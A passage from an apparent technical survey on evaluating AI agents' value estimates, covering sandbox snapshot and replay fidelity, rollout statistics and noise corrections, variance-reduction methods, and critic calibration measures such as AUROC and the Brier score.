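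To test a reset, investigators need to compare the restored copies with the live run, or with a separate run that re-executes the recorded actions. Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed the problem here, because they matched each other perfectly.

How serious the fault is depends on the claim. It rules out exact replay. For a claim about probabilities, a different stretch of random numbers would normally be just as good, and the restored runs differed from the live ones about as often as one would expect from unrelated random numbers, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp put at 45% and 84% of states. The agreement among the five copies would do more harm to such a claim, because someone who used them to estimate the chance of an event would have counted one run five times.

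Disagreement can also mislead, because it does not always come from a bad reset. In an earlier version without fixed seeds, restored runs differed from the live run in 11 and 19 of the 24 states, but two live runs with no restoration differed from each other in 13 and 18. Without this baseline, nobody could tell how much of the disagreement came from the reset.

The final grade never differed in any version, because the script kept retrying until the calls worked. Checking only outcomes would therefore have missed the problem. It is unknown whether the different tool failures would have changed a language model's behaviour, but they would at least have changed its history, and so the information its next prediction depends on.

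Zero differences in 24 states is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If the states were a random sample, a true rate of up to 14% would still be compatible with that result, and these states were not a random sample. A useful certificate therefore reports:

- how many states the investigators tried to restore, including failed attempts
- which policy continued the runs
- what they compared, such as tool results, stored data or final grades
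- how often restored runs matched the live run, and how often two unrestored runs matched each other
- whether the check detects errors that the investigators introduce on purpose

### How strict the comparison should be

A replay can match the original's final result but not its data, or its data but not its printed output. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured how much the choice of comparison matters. In fresh environments, they re-executed the code recorded in all 71 failed runs from an archive of a GPT-4o-based agent's AppWorld runs. In plain replay, they set the random seed once at the start, and in a second method, they reset it to the same number before every interaction. A run counted as reproduced only if it matched the archive twice.

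| What had to match | Plain replay | Reseeding before each interaction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed output, databases and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 | 26 |
| Databases and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 | 4 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 | 0 |

The verdict here includes how many tests passed and how many failed. The last run was too slow to finish under either method, so its final state is unknown.

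Most of the gap of 26 comes from the expiry times of login tokens, strings that prove the user has logged in. Plain replay failed the strictest comparison in 29 runs, and in 25 of these the first mismatch was a token's expiry time. When Liu and Lu let the rest of the code run, 24 of the 25 ended with the right databases and verdict. The other four of the 29 printed the right text but left different data in the phone app, including password reset codes.

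If the claim is only about how the recorded code ends, rejecting a replay because an expiry time differs would be too strict. If a live agent will take over, the printed text matters because the agent reads it. Liu and Lu point out that an agent could react to a changed observation, and their replays of fixed code can't show whether it would.

Even the strictest comparison did not detect one difference between reseeding and plain replay. In one run, the recorded code logged in 20 times, and both methods passed every check. Reseeding produced the same token for all 20 logins, as in the archived log, while plain replay produced 20 different tokens. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out with the latest token and tried to keep using the first one. After reseeding, the first token was the one just cancelled, so the app rejected it. After plain replay, it still worked, and the program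 added a playlist to the account. The app kept its list of cancelled tokens in memory, outside the databases that Liu and Lu compared.

This is one run with a program designed to reveal the difference, so we can't infer from it how common such problems are. Liu and Lu found no mismatches in a check of 12 runs on another benchmark. But the example shows that a certificate covers only the quantities it compares, and that a later action can depend on quantities it leaves out.

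Reseeding before every interaction would be a mistake when testing claims about probabilities, although the figure of 68 out of 71 might suggest doing so. Reseeding supplies the same random numbers at every step, so events that should be independent become copies of one another. For example, a tool that fails whenever the first draw is low would fail at every step or at none.

It is also safer to save the state before grading, because a grader can change what a later export reads. When Liu and Lu exported the databases after the benchmark's grading program had run, the strict counts fell from 42 to 35 and from 68 to 58. The grader had redirected the export function to other copies of some databases. The original data were intact, and the drop disappeared when Liu and Lu exported from the right place.

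### What a snapshot costs

Snapshots of a whole sandbox used to be slow enough to discourage frequent use. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, describe a system that takes milliseconds. They compared it with E2B and CubeSandbox, which save an entire virtual machine, and with copying the files and re-executing the agent's actions. The averages come from software repair tasks in which the agent often backtracks:

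| Method | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy files, re-execute actions | 313 ms, once per run | 14,221 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

Repeating actions took about half of the 14 seconds for re-execution, and restarting the agent and reloading its indexes took most of the rest.

DeltaBox is fast because little changes between steps, on average about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the file data. It saves the files by freezing the current layer of changes and putting an empty layer on top. It saves the running process by making a duplicate that shares memory with the original until one of them changes something. It does both while the agent waits for the model's reply, so the agent loses no time. If it has discarded the duplicate to free memory, it restores the process from a stored image in 9.29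 ms. It can also start up to 64 copies from one moment, in 0.55 to 5.1 ms each, which is useful for rollouts.

Another advantage of copying a whole process is that the copy includes the current state of any random-number generator inside it, even one that nobody remembered to list. The investigator then has to reseed the copies before using them for rollouts.

A fast reset may not restore the earlier state exactly. Dong and colleagues report that DeltaBox's file system passed all 61 of their correctness checks, but these checks don't compare an agent's restored run with its live one. DeltaBox also does not reset some things, including the operating system's kernel and any files outside the task's repository. If an agent edits system settings, changes made after the restored moment could therefore remain after a reset.

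Saving takes longer when many sandboxes share a machine. Wu and colleagues found that saving 64 processes of 1 GB each at once took 47 seconds. With 96 sandboxes on one host, saving everything after every turn made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long. Crab reduces this delay by tracking what each turn changes in the operating system. Up to 87% of turns left nothing to save, and even with one crash per task, Crab added less than 2% to the running time.

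### What no snapshot captures

Restoring a sandbox snapshot does not undo what the agent did outside the sandbox, such as writing to a company's live database or sending a message. Dong and colleagues note that undoing such actions needs outside cooperation, for example from a service that can cancel a transaction or a system that holds messages back until the run is final. An investigator can replace the service with a simulated one, but the results then depend on how good the simulation is. Physical surroundings are even harder to restore.

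For many language-model agents, the snapshot also excludes the model, because it runs on a company's servers and the agent reaches it by sending requests. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether such a model returns the same reply when a request is repeated. When they sent identical requests with the same seed through an outside provider, none of the four repeated calls they could compare returned the same reply, whereas all 34 repeated calls did on a system they controlled.

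Four comparisons are very few, and the provider may have ignored the seed. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite work showing that replies can vary even at temperature 0, and that the hardware and the number of requests processed together can change the result.

Exact replay may be impossible for an agent that depends on a hosted model, even with a good sandbox snapshot. Claims about probabilities are still testable while the provider serves the same model under the same settings. If the provider changes the model, new rollouts come from a different policy. Asking the new model how confident it is at step 40 would not reveal what the old one expected, so investigators who may need that forecast should record it during the original run.

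## Running the agent forward many times

After restoring a coding agent to step 40, an investigator can estimate its chance of success from there by starting many rollouts and averaging their returns. With $K$ rollouts from state $s$ and returns $G_1, \dots, G_K$, the estimate is

$$\hat{V}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} G_i$$

This average is the reference value for the state. If success returns 1 and failure returns 0, it equals the share of rollouts that succeed. The average can test only accuracy claims, however large $K$ is.

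Even a single rollout gives an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average. From a state with a 70% chance of success, each rollout returns 0 or 1, but the results average 0.7 over many rollouts. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, prove this for language models that reason in internal activations instead of words. They add random noise to the model's reasoning from a chosen step onwards and record whether the final answer is right. Their proof shows that this outcome is an unbiased estimate of the noisy policy's chance of success from that step or any later one. For an earlier step, it would describe a different policy, which runs without noise at first and then with it. Similarly, an investigator who turned on exploration at step 40 and used the outcome to score a prediction from step 20 would be measuring the wrong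 policy.

### How precise the average is

The standard error is the typical distance between the average and the true value. It equals the standard deviation of a single return divided by $\sqrt{K}$, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts. For the robot whose moves sometimes fail, returns from the first cell have a standard deviation of about 1.9. With 20 rollouts the standard error is 0.43, which is too large to establish that the true value, 0.67, is above zero.

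For a success probability $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$. Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on $p$. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-Guided Gate*, apply it to rollouts with returns between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$\left|\hat{V}(s) - V(s)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2K}}$$

| Rollouts | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Standard error at p = 0.1 | Hoeffding bound, 95% |
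|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.224 | 0.134 | 0.607 |
| 20 | 0.112 | 0.067 | 0.304 |
| 256 | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.043 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the average. If 14 of 20 rollouts succeed, the interval runs from roughly 50% to 90%, so the result is consistent with a claimed success rate of 70%, but also with many other rates. Hoeffding's bound is wider because it holds for any distribution of returns and any number of rollouts. The two-standard-error rule assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is a poor assumption with five rollouts or when $p$ is close to 0 or 1.

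Researchers often accept moderate precision. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) estimates its ground-truth success rates from 64 to 128 episodes per setting, with standard errors of at most 6.3 percentage points at 64 episodes and 4.5 at 128.

### How noise makes predictions look worse

An investigator who scores a prediction $q$ against $\hat{V}$ measures two errors at once, the prediction's and the reference value's. For success probabilities, the expected squared error is

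$$\mathbb{E}\left[(q-\hat{V})^2\right] = (q-V)^2 + \frac{V(1-V)}{K}$$

This follows from splitting $q-\hat{V}$ into $(q-V)+(V-\hat{V})$. Squaring the sum gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because $\hat{V}$ equals $V$ on average, and the second square averages to the squared standard error of $\hat{V}$. With 20 rollouts per state, a perfect critic would therefore appear to have a typical error of 0.11 on states with a true value of 0.5.

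The investigator can remove this inflation by subtracting an estimate of it:

$$(q-\hat{V})^2 - \frac{\hat{V}(1-\hat{V})}{K-1}$$

The divisor is $K-1$ because $\hat{V}(1-\hat{V})$ is, on average, slightly smaller than $V(1-V)$. For returns other than 0 and 1, the amount to subtract is the sample variance of the returns divided by $K$.

Suppose a critic outputs 0.70 and 10 of 20 rollouts succeed. Subtracting the correction of 0.013 from the raw squared error of 0.040 leaves 0.027, or an error of about 0.16 instead of 0.20. If the critic had output 0.55, the corrected figure would be negative. A negative squared error makes no sense for a single state, but the investigator should still include it when averaging over many states, because replacing negative figures with zero would bring back some of the upward bias.

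Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, study a correction of the same form, which they credit to meteorologists, for estimates of calibration error. They group predictions with the same stated probability and compare that probability with how often the event occurs in that group. With the correction, the number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows with the square root of the number of groups rather than in proportion to it.

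Absolute errors have no equally simple correction. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared value estimates for language models with reference values from 20 rollouts per state, and most of the average absolute errors were between 0.14 and 0.22. With that many rollouts, even a perfect predictor would show an average absolute error of about 0.09 on states with a true value of 0.5, and less on others. Noise in the reference values may therefore account for a noticeable part of the reported errors. It also makes the methods look more similar than they are, because it adds more to a small absolute error than to a large one.

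Changes in value are even harder to measure because both estimates being compared are noisy. *TPPO* (2026) checks whether a critic's estimate rises and falls along a piece of reasoning as rollout averages do, but cautions that these averages are also sampled estimates. Suppose the true chance of success drops from 55% to 45% between two points. With 20 rollouts from each point, the averages would show a rise about a fifth of the time and tie another tenth of the time. In those cases, a critic that correctly showed the drop would appear to be wrong.

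### One state or many

How to divide a fixed number of rollouts depends on the claim. Suppose the claim is that a critic is too optimistic on average. The investigator picks $n$ states, runs $K$ rollouts from each and averages the differences between prediction and return. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of such an average for benchmark questions, and the same formula works for states:

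$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{n}\left(B + \frac{W}{K}\right)$$

Here $B$ is the variance of the critic's true error from state to state, and $W$ is the average variance of a single return from a fixed state. For a fixed total number of rollouts, $nK$, the variance is lowest at $K=1$. The next table shows three ways to divide 1,000 rollouts. It uses Miller's example of success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and assumes a critic that gives every state the same value.

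| Division of 1,000 rollouts | Standard error of the average bias | Standard error for one state at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 states, 1 rollout each | 0.016 | 0.50 |
| 50 states, 20 rollouts each | 0.043 | 0.11 |
| 4 states, 250 rollouts each | 0.145 | 0.03 |

Running one rollout from each of many states is the best way to estimate a critic's average bias, but it provides almost no information about any particular state. Testing a claim about step 40 of one run requires many rollouts from step 40. With a better critic, whose errors vary less between states, concentrating the rollouts on a few states would sacrifice less precision in the estimate of average bias.

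The average bias can be zero even when the errors are large, such as +0.3 on half of the states and −0.3 on the other half. Measuring the average squared error takes at least two rollouts per state, because the noise correction divides by $K-1$. With two returns, $G_1$ and $G_2$, the corrected squared error simplifies to $(q-G_1)(q-G_2)$.

The original run is itself one rollout from every state it visited, so finding an average bias doesn't require a reset. But all the states in a run share one outcome, and the critic's errors at consecutive steps are probably similar. A thousand states from 20 runs therefore contain much less information than a thousand states each from a separate run. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this grouping. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

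It also matters whether the claim covers only the chosen states or the agent's behaviour in general. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from sampling different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Sampling more answers per question reduces only prediction noise, but this can still help a lot if the set of tasks is fixed. In one comparison of two training runs on software repair tasks, prediction noise was about six times data noise, so averaging 36 predictions per task would have cut the total error to about a quarter.

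### Events that seldom happen

The usual standard error fails for rare events. If an agent deletes the wrong file in none of 256 rollouts, the formula $\sqrt{\hat{V}(1-\hat{V})/K}$ gives an error of zero, even though the risk may not be zero. A better approach is to find the largest risk compatible with seeing no cases. If the true probability is $p$, the chance of no cases in $K$ independent rollouts is $(1-p)^K$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper 95% bound of about $3/K$.

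Zero cases in 256 rollouts therefore rule out risks above about 1.2%, and zero in 1,000 rule out risks above 0.3%. Supporting a claim that the agent does something less than once in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 rollouts without a case. The bound of $3/n$ is one-sided, and the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about $3.7/n$.

### What the rollouts cost

With a small game-playing network, thousands of rollouts may take seconds. Language-model agents are much slower. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ProAct*, report that a model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs 3 to 6 seconds to reason about and choose a single action in a game. At 4 seconds a step, 256 rollouts of 50 steps take

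$$256 \times 50 \times 4 = 51{,}200 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 14 hours of serial generation for one state. Twenty rollouts take a little over an hour. For an agent that runs commands, the time that its tools take comes on top.

The rollouts are independent, so the investigator can run them in parallel. If 64 copies ran at once without slowing one another down, the 14 hours would shrink to about 13 minutes. The total computation would stay the same, though, and checking 100 states would multiply it by 100. Many shortcuts that reduce the computation also change the quantity that the investigator measures.

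### Errors that more rollouts do not remove

The simplest shortcut is to stop each rollout early. The effect of this depends on the discount factor. With a constant reward at every step and $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards after step 50 make up only 0.5% of the value, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ they make up 61%. For the robot in the row of cells, stopping after four steps and counting unfinished runs as failures would give a 50% chance of reaching the goal, although the robot always gets there eventually. Stopping early causes no bias if the claim includes the same limit. Otherwise, the investigator should report how many runs were unfinished and calculate the result both as if they had all failed and as if they had all succeeded.

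We can also stop each rollout early and let a value model estimate the rest of the return, which is called bootstrapping. Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *ReST-RL*, use bootstrapping to guide a search for better answers. They show that, under certain assumptions, estimates from the shortened rollouts are still unbiased and vary no more than those from complete ones. This requires an unbiased value model, so the argument is circular when that model is the critic under test. If rewards come only at the end and the critic overestimates every state by 0.2, a reference value bootstrapped from the critic will also be 0.2 too high, and the critic will appear to have no error.

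Lowering the temperature changes the policy, so although the rollouts become more alike, they don't measure the original policy more precisely. Miller warns against this under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!" One example is a true-or-false test on which a model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between one third and 1. Its average score is 67% at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the model always gives the likelier answer, and the average rises to 75%. The change on a single question can be much larger, such as from a 60% chance of a correct answer to 100%.

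Experiments with other aims often use different sampling settings for the original runs and the continuations. *ExTra* (2026) tests whether a measure of a language model's uncertainty can identify promising pieces of unfinished reasoning. It takes these pieces from runs at temperature 1.0, but values each one using 16 continuations at temperature 0.7, with top-p sampling at 0.9. These values are valid for the policy that generated the continuations, but they would be the wrong reference for what the policy that generated the original runs expected or achieved.

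The choice of starting states can also distort the result. *ExTra* uses 22 difficult maths problems on which the model produced at least one right and one wrong answer. This is sensible for ranking attempts at the same problem, because attempts that all succeed or all fail can't be ranked by success. But a critic's average error on these problems would not carry over to ordinary use, where many states are almost certain to lead to success or failure.

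Choosing states for their large apparent errors is worse. If a perfect critic is tested on 1,000 states, each with a true value of 0.5, using 20 rollouts per state, about 41 states will show an error of 0.25 or more by chance alone. An investigator who picks out these 41 as the critic's worst mistakes needs to run new rollouts from them, which will shrink most of the errors.

The most drastic shortcut is to let a faster policy finish the run. Yu and colleagues used random play because their language model was so slow. In 2048, a puzzle about sliding and merging numbered tiles, random play completed more than 1,000 rollouts in under 3 seconds. They used the results as a training signal, which helped the model learn. The results would be wrong as a reference value for the model's own predictions, because they estimate how well random play would do from that position.

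In Sokoban, random play rarely solves a level, so almost every position gets a value close to zero, including positions from which a trained agent would solve the level nearly every time. Training worked better with 10 random rollouts per estimate than with 100 or 1,000. Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger averages diluted the few successes, which made good and bad moves look alike. More rollouts gave a more precise estimate of the value of random play, but that value was nearly the same for every move.

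### Getting more information from each rollout

Some methods reduce the noise without changing the quantity being estimated. One of them, called common random numbers, compares two agents, or two actions from the same state, by exposing both to the same chance events. If a tool fails at the same point for both agents, the failure affects both returns and largely cancels out of the difference. With $n$ pairs of runs, the variance of the average difference falls by $2/n$ times the covariance of the two returns.

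In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) measured the benefit of pairing in a simulated economy by comparing tax policies with and without a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlations between the two outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, pairing gives the same precision as ten times as many independent runs. In one comparison, the estimated change in wealth inequality was −0.039. The 95% interval ran from −0.097 to 0.018 when Sharma treated the runs as independent, and from −0.052 to −0.027 when Sharma paired them. A negative correlation would have made pairing less precise than independent runs.

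Sharing a seed is often not enough when agents act differently. If one agent makes an extra tool call, that call uses a random number, and every later draw no longer lines up with the other agent's. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, avoids this by attaching each draw to an event, such as the second attempt to read a certain customer record, so both agents get the same result when they reach that event. Random numbers can also be shared when sampling the models' tokens. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) finds that this can reduce the number of samples needed to compare language models.

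Common random numbers are harmful when the aim is to estimate a single reference value. Sakib gives the effective number of rollouts as

$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of the variance that comes from the environment's chance events. If this share is one half and 256 rollouts all face the same events, they are worth about two independent ones, which is why each rollout needs its own seed.

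Control variates can help with a single value. The idea is to find a quantity $w$ that varies together with the return and whose true average $\omega$ is known, and then to correct each return for how far $w$ happened to be from that average:

$$G' = G - c\,(w-\omega)$$

The correction averages zero for any fixed $c$, so the estimate remains unbiased. The best choice of $c$ multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $G$ and $w$.

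Luck is a useful choice of $w$. After each chance event, the investigator measures luck by taking the value of the situation that arose and subtracting the average value of all the situations that could have arisen. Suppose the robot in the row of cells stalls once in the first cell and then goes straight to the goal, for a return of 1. The stall was bad luck worth −1. The next three moves could have failed but didn't, which was good luck worth 0.43, 0.61 and 0.29. The total is 0.33, and subtracting it from the return leaves 0.67, the true value of the first cell. Because this calculation uses the exact value function and the policy involves no chance, every run gives the same answer after the correction. With a less accurate value function, some noise would remain.

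Poker researchers have developed this idea furthest, because matches against people are slow and the cards add a lot of luck. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) corrects for the cards and for the random choices of any player whose strategy is known. It also averages over the private cards that this player could have held, given how the hand went. In a million hands of no-limit Texas hold'em between two copies of a program, this reduced the standard deviation from 25.96 to 8.10 chips per hand, so a match would need only about a tenth as many hands for the same precision.

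Burch and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased for any fixed value function, even a poor one. An investigator could therefore use the critic under test for the correction, although bootstrapping from it would be circular. A bad critic would leave more noise but would not shift the average. The method requires the true probabilities of the chance events and a value for each situation that could have arisen. For a coding agent, it would work better for tool failures that a simulator produces at a known rate than for the unpredictable behaviour of a live website.

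The value function must not depend on the results that it corrects. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) tuned a value function on 10,000 hands from matches between the poker program Pluribus and human professionals, so that the results varied as little as possible. Every player then appeared to win more than two big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand. This is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. The figure is also implausibly large, since poker players consider even a tenth of a big blind per hand an immense win rate. Kim and Sandholm could also tune the function to produce overwhelming statistical evidence that a player had won, or that the same player had lost. They recommend fixing the value function before looking at the data. They also found that giving less weight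 to hands with uncertain value estimates could reduce the number of hands needed by up to 43%, but this may introduce some bias.

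## Scoring value estimates and stated confidence against rollouts

Researchers compared value estimates with actual returns well before anyone trained language models by reinforcement learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), van Hasselt, Guez and Silver trained deep Q-learning agents on Atari games and compared the network's average value estimate during training with the discounted return that the trained agent collected. The estimates were too high. In two games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, they rose far above the actual returns, and the agents' scores dropped at the same time.

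Q-learning tends to overestimate because it values the next state by the highest of its estimates for the available actions, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If ten actions are all worth 0 and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.5. Van Hasselt and colleagues reduced this bias by using one network to select the action and another to estimate its value.

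### Reasoning in text as a test bed

Checking individual value estimates requires many returns from each state, which takes a lot of computation in most environments. Mathematical reasoning by a language model is an exception. The state is the problem plus the text the model has written so far, and each action adds one token. An investigator can therefore return to any point by giving the model that text again, without restoring a sandbox, and a program can check the final answer. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value of a state is the probability that the model will end with the correct answer.

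Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (*VinePPO*, 2025) used rollouts to check the critic of a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained with PPO on competition problems. They ran 256 rollouts from each reasoning step and counted the critic's prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of their average return. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to about 65% late in training. It often gave high values to states with almost no chance of success and low values to promising ones. Its errors also grew as a solution progressed. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic had memorised typical openings and generalised poorly to the more varied text that followed.

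Some of the misses must come from noise in the reference values. With 256 rollouts and a true value of 0.5, even a perfect critic would miss the 0.05 tolerance about 12% of the time. At a true value of 0.1 or 0.9, it would miss less than 1% of the time. The PPO critic missed at least 35% of the time, so most of its misses came from errors in its own estimates.

Kazemnejad and colleagues propose replacing the critic with the average of nine fresh rollouts per step, which scored 70–90% on the same test. An average of nine rollouts can only be a multiple of 1/9, and neither 4/9 nor 5/9 is within 0.05 of 0.5, so the method will usually fail on states with middling values. It could therefore score 70% or more only if most states were almost certain to lead to success or to failure. This means that reference noise matters even less here than the 12% suggests, and that the critic scored 65% on mostly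 easy cases.

A second test measured how often the critic picked the best of five possible next steps from the same point. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the critic stayed near that level for most of training. Noise is a bigger problem in this test because most steps in the data hardly changed the chance of success. If five steps are equally good, the "best" one is just the one with the luckiest rollouts, and no critic could identify it. But the sets of nine fresh rollouts did pick out the top step with high accuracy, which they couldn't have done if the ranking were pure luck. Ties may have helped them a little, because two sets of rollouts agree exactly when every step leads to certain success, while a critic's decimal estimates rarely match exactly. The critic probably did rank steps poorly, but its exact score is hard to interpret.

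The usual health check for a critic gave no warning. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the training targets that the predictions account for:

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{target} - \text{prediction})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{target})}$$

Explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9 in these experiments, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. However, a critic can score this well and still rank steps no better than chance. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that only distinguishes between these two kinds of problem has an explained variance of 0.81 against the final outcomes, even though it gives the same value to every possible next step in a given problem.

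Explained variance can also mislead when a critic's training targets partly consist of its own earlier predictions. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained such a critic in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*. Its explained variance quickly approached 1 while the policy's training remained unstable, because the critic was largely matching its own predictions. They also found an error that an investigator can spot without running rollouts. A critic with an unlimited output range predicted values below 0 and above 1, although the rewards could only be 0 or 1.

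### Knowing the problem but not the attempt

Chen and colleagues compared critics with a much cruder estimate, the group average, which takes the average result of several attempts at a problem and assigns it to every point in every attempt. Their State Value Estimation Benchmark includes a set of about 5,000 states from roughly 1,000 maths problems. They froze a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained critics on its recorded attempts, and measured the average absolute error against 20 rollouts per state. The ranges in the table cover two training settings, which differ in whether the targets include the critic's own later predictions.

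| Estimate | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| Group average of 40 attempts | 0.164 |
| Critic, on problems it had not seen | 0.161–0.169 |
| Critic, on problems it had trained on | 0.152–0.158 |

With 20 rollouts, noise alone can produce an error of about 0.09, but subtracting that from the measured 0.16 would overcorrect, because noise sometimes cancels a real error. If the real errors and the noise both follow bell curves, a measured error of 0.16 corresponds to a real one of about 0.13, even if every state's value is as noisy as possible. The critics' errors are therefore real but somewhat smaller than measured. The same correction widens the gap between the best critic and the group average only from 0.012 to about 0.015, so we can still conclude that the two are about equally accurate.

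Chen and colleagues also subtracted the group average from the critic's predictions, and most of the differences were close to zero. This comparison doesn't use the 20-rollout references, so noise in those references can't explain the result.

The critic did no better than the group average, but it matched that average on problems it had never seen, whereas computing the average requires 40 attempts at the problem. The critic had evidently learned to estimate how hard a problem is for the model, but had learned little about how well a particular attempt was going.

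### Flat values along an attempt

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimated the value at 19 points along each of 64 attempts by a 4-billion-parameter model. They started with 128 rollouts per point and added more, up to 256, until the 95% interval extended no more than 0.04 on either side of the estimate. This puts the extra rollouts where the outcome is most uncertain. The reference values often changed sharply from one point to the next while the critic's predictions hardly moved, a failure they call value flattening.

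Their most striking examples are attempts selected for large changes, and selecting this way also favours changes exaggerated by chance in the rollouts. But with 256 rollouts at each point, noise would rarely produce a change of more than about 0.15, even among the roughly 1,200 pairs of neighbouring points. Their plot of the changes between all neighbouring points shows the same pattern as the selected examples.

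They trace the flattening partly to the critic's training loss. PPO commonly trains the critic to predict the final reward $R$ from every token of an attempt. The loss is the mean squared error over all tokens. If an attempt has $T$ tokens, $v_i$ is the critic's prediction at token number $i$, and $\bar v$ is the average prediction, the loss splits into two terms:

$$\text{loss} = \underbrace{(R-\bar v)^2}_{\text{error of the average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(v_i-\bar v)^2}_{\text{variance along the attempt}}$$

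The second term is the variance of the predictions within the attempt, so the loss penalises any change in the predicted value. Suppose the chance of success is 50% for the first half of an attempt and then becomes either 80% or 20%, with equal probability. If it drops to 20% and the attempt fails, predicting the true values gives a loss of 0.145, of which 0.0225 is the variance penalty. Predicting their average, 0.35, throughout would remove the penalty and reduce the loss to 0.1225.

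However, a critic could only do this if it knew from the start how the attempt would turn out. Averaged over all attempts, the true values give a loss of 0.205, while a constant prediction of 0.5 gives 0.25, so the penalty doesn't make flat predictions the best answer in the long run. *Start Classifying* (2026) notes that squared error is a statistically valid way to learn the expected return, and attributes the problem to optimisation and calibration. The equation describes a pressure on the critic during training, but only experiments can show how much flattening it causes.

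Li and colleagues give a second explanation. Neighbouring states differ by a single token, so training on all of them repeats nearly the same update many times. They tested both explanations together by training the critic at only three or four widely spaced points per attempt. The squared error in the shape of the value curve fell by 36% at 30% of the way through, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. This fits their account but doesn't separate the two causes. The critics also had different policies to predict, because each policy was trained alongside its critic.

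Li and colleagues also found flattening outside language models. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a slippery grid to reach a goal without falling into holes, and the value of a square is the probability of reaching the goal from it. They compared the critic's values with the ground truth for every square. As they enlarged the grid and kept the training settings fixed, the critic's values became smoother and less accurate. Some of this may be ordinary undertraining, since the critic had more squares to learn with the same settings.

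Even a flat critic could get the direction of changes right, but *TPPO* reports that PPO critics don't. In one example, a model wrongly claimed that the equation it was solving had only one solution. Its chance of success, estimated from rollouts, fell by 0.99, while the critic's estimate rose by 0.04. Across many such intervals, the critic's estimate moved in the same direction as the rollout estimate 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last.

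Noise could produce a score near 50% if most real changes were tiny. In a separate test with a frozen policy, *TPPO* therefore reports accuracy only on intervals where the measured change was large compared with its noise. The standard critic scored 51.2% (95% interval 49.6% to 52.7%), compared with 50.5% under a looser filter. Some of the remaining changes may still be noise, so even a perfect critic would not score 100%. A redesigned critic, which adds up a contribution from each token, reached 53.9% on the filtered intervals, which suggests they contained some signal that the standard critic almost entirely missed.

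### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Because these values are probabilities of success, the same measures work for critics and for confidence that an agent states in words. Suppose an agent completes 30% of its tasks, and three forecasters predict its success:

| Forecaster | Forecast for tasks it completes | Forecast for tasks it fails | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
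| A | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| B | 90% | 80% | 0.59 | 1 | 0.45 |
| C | 90% | 10% | 0.10 | 1 | 0.01 |

Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of the events it gives a 30% chance happen. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Forecasts are sorted into bins, and the error is the average gap between the mean forecast and the actual frequency in each bin, weighted by the number of forecasts in the bin.

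Forecaster A's forecasts are useless for deciding which tasks to give the agent, because that requires discrimination, meaning higher forecasts for successes than for failures. AUROC measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Forecaster B discriminates perfectly, even though its forecasts are far too optimistic.

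The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better, and it reflects both qualities. If the true probability of success is $p$, the forecast is $c$, and the outcome $Y$ is 1 or 0, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(c-Y)^2\right] = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

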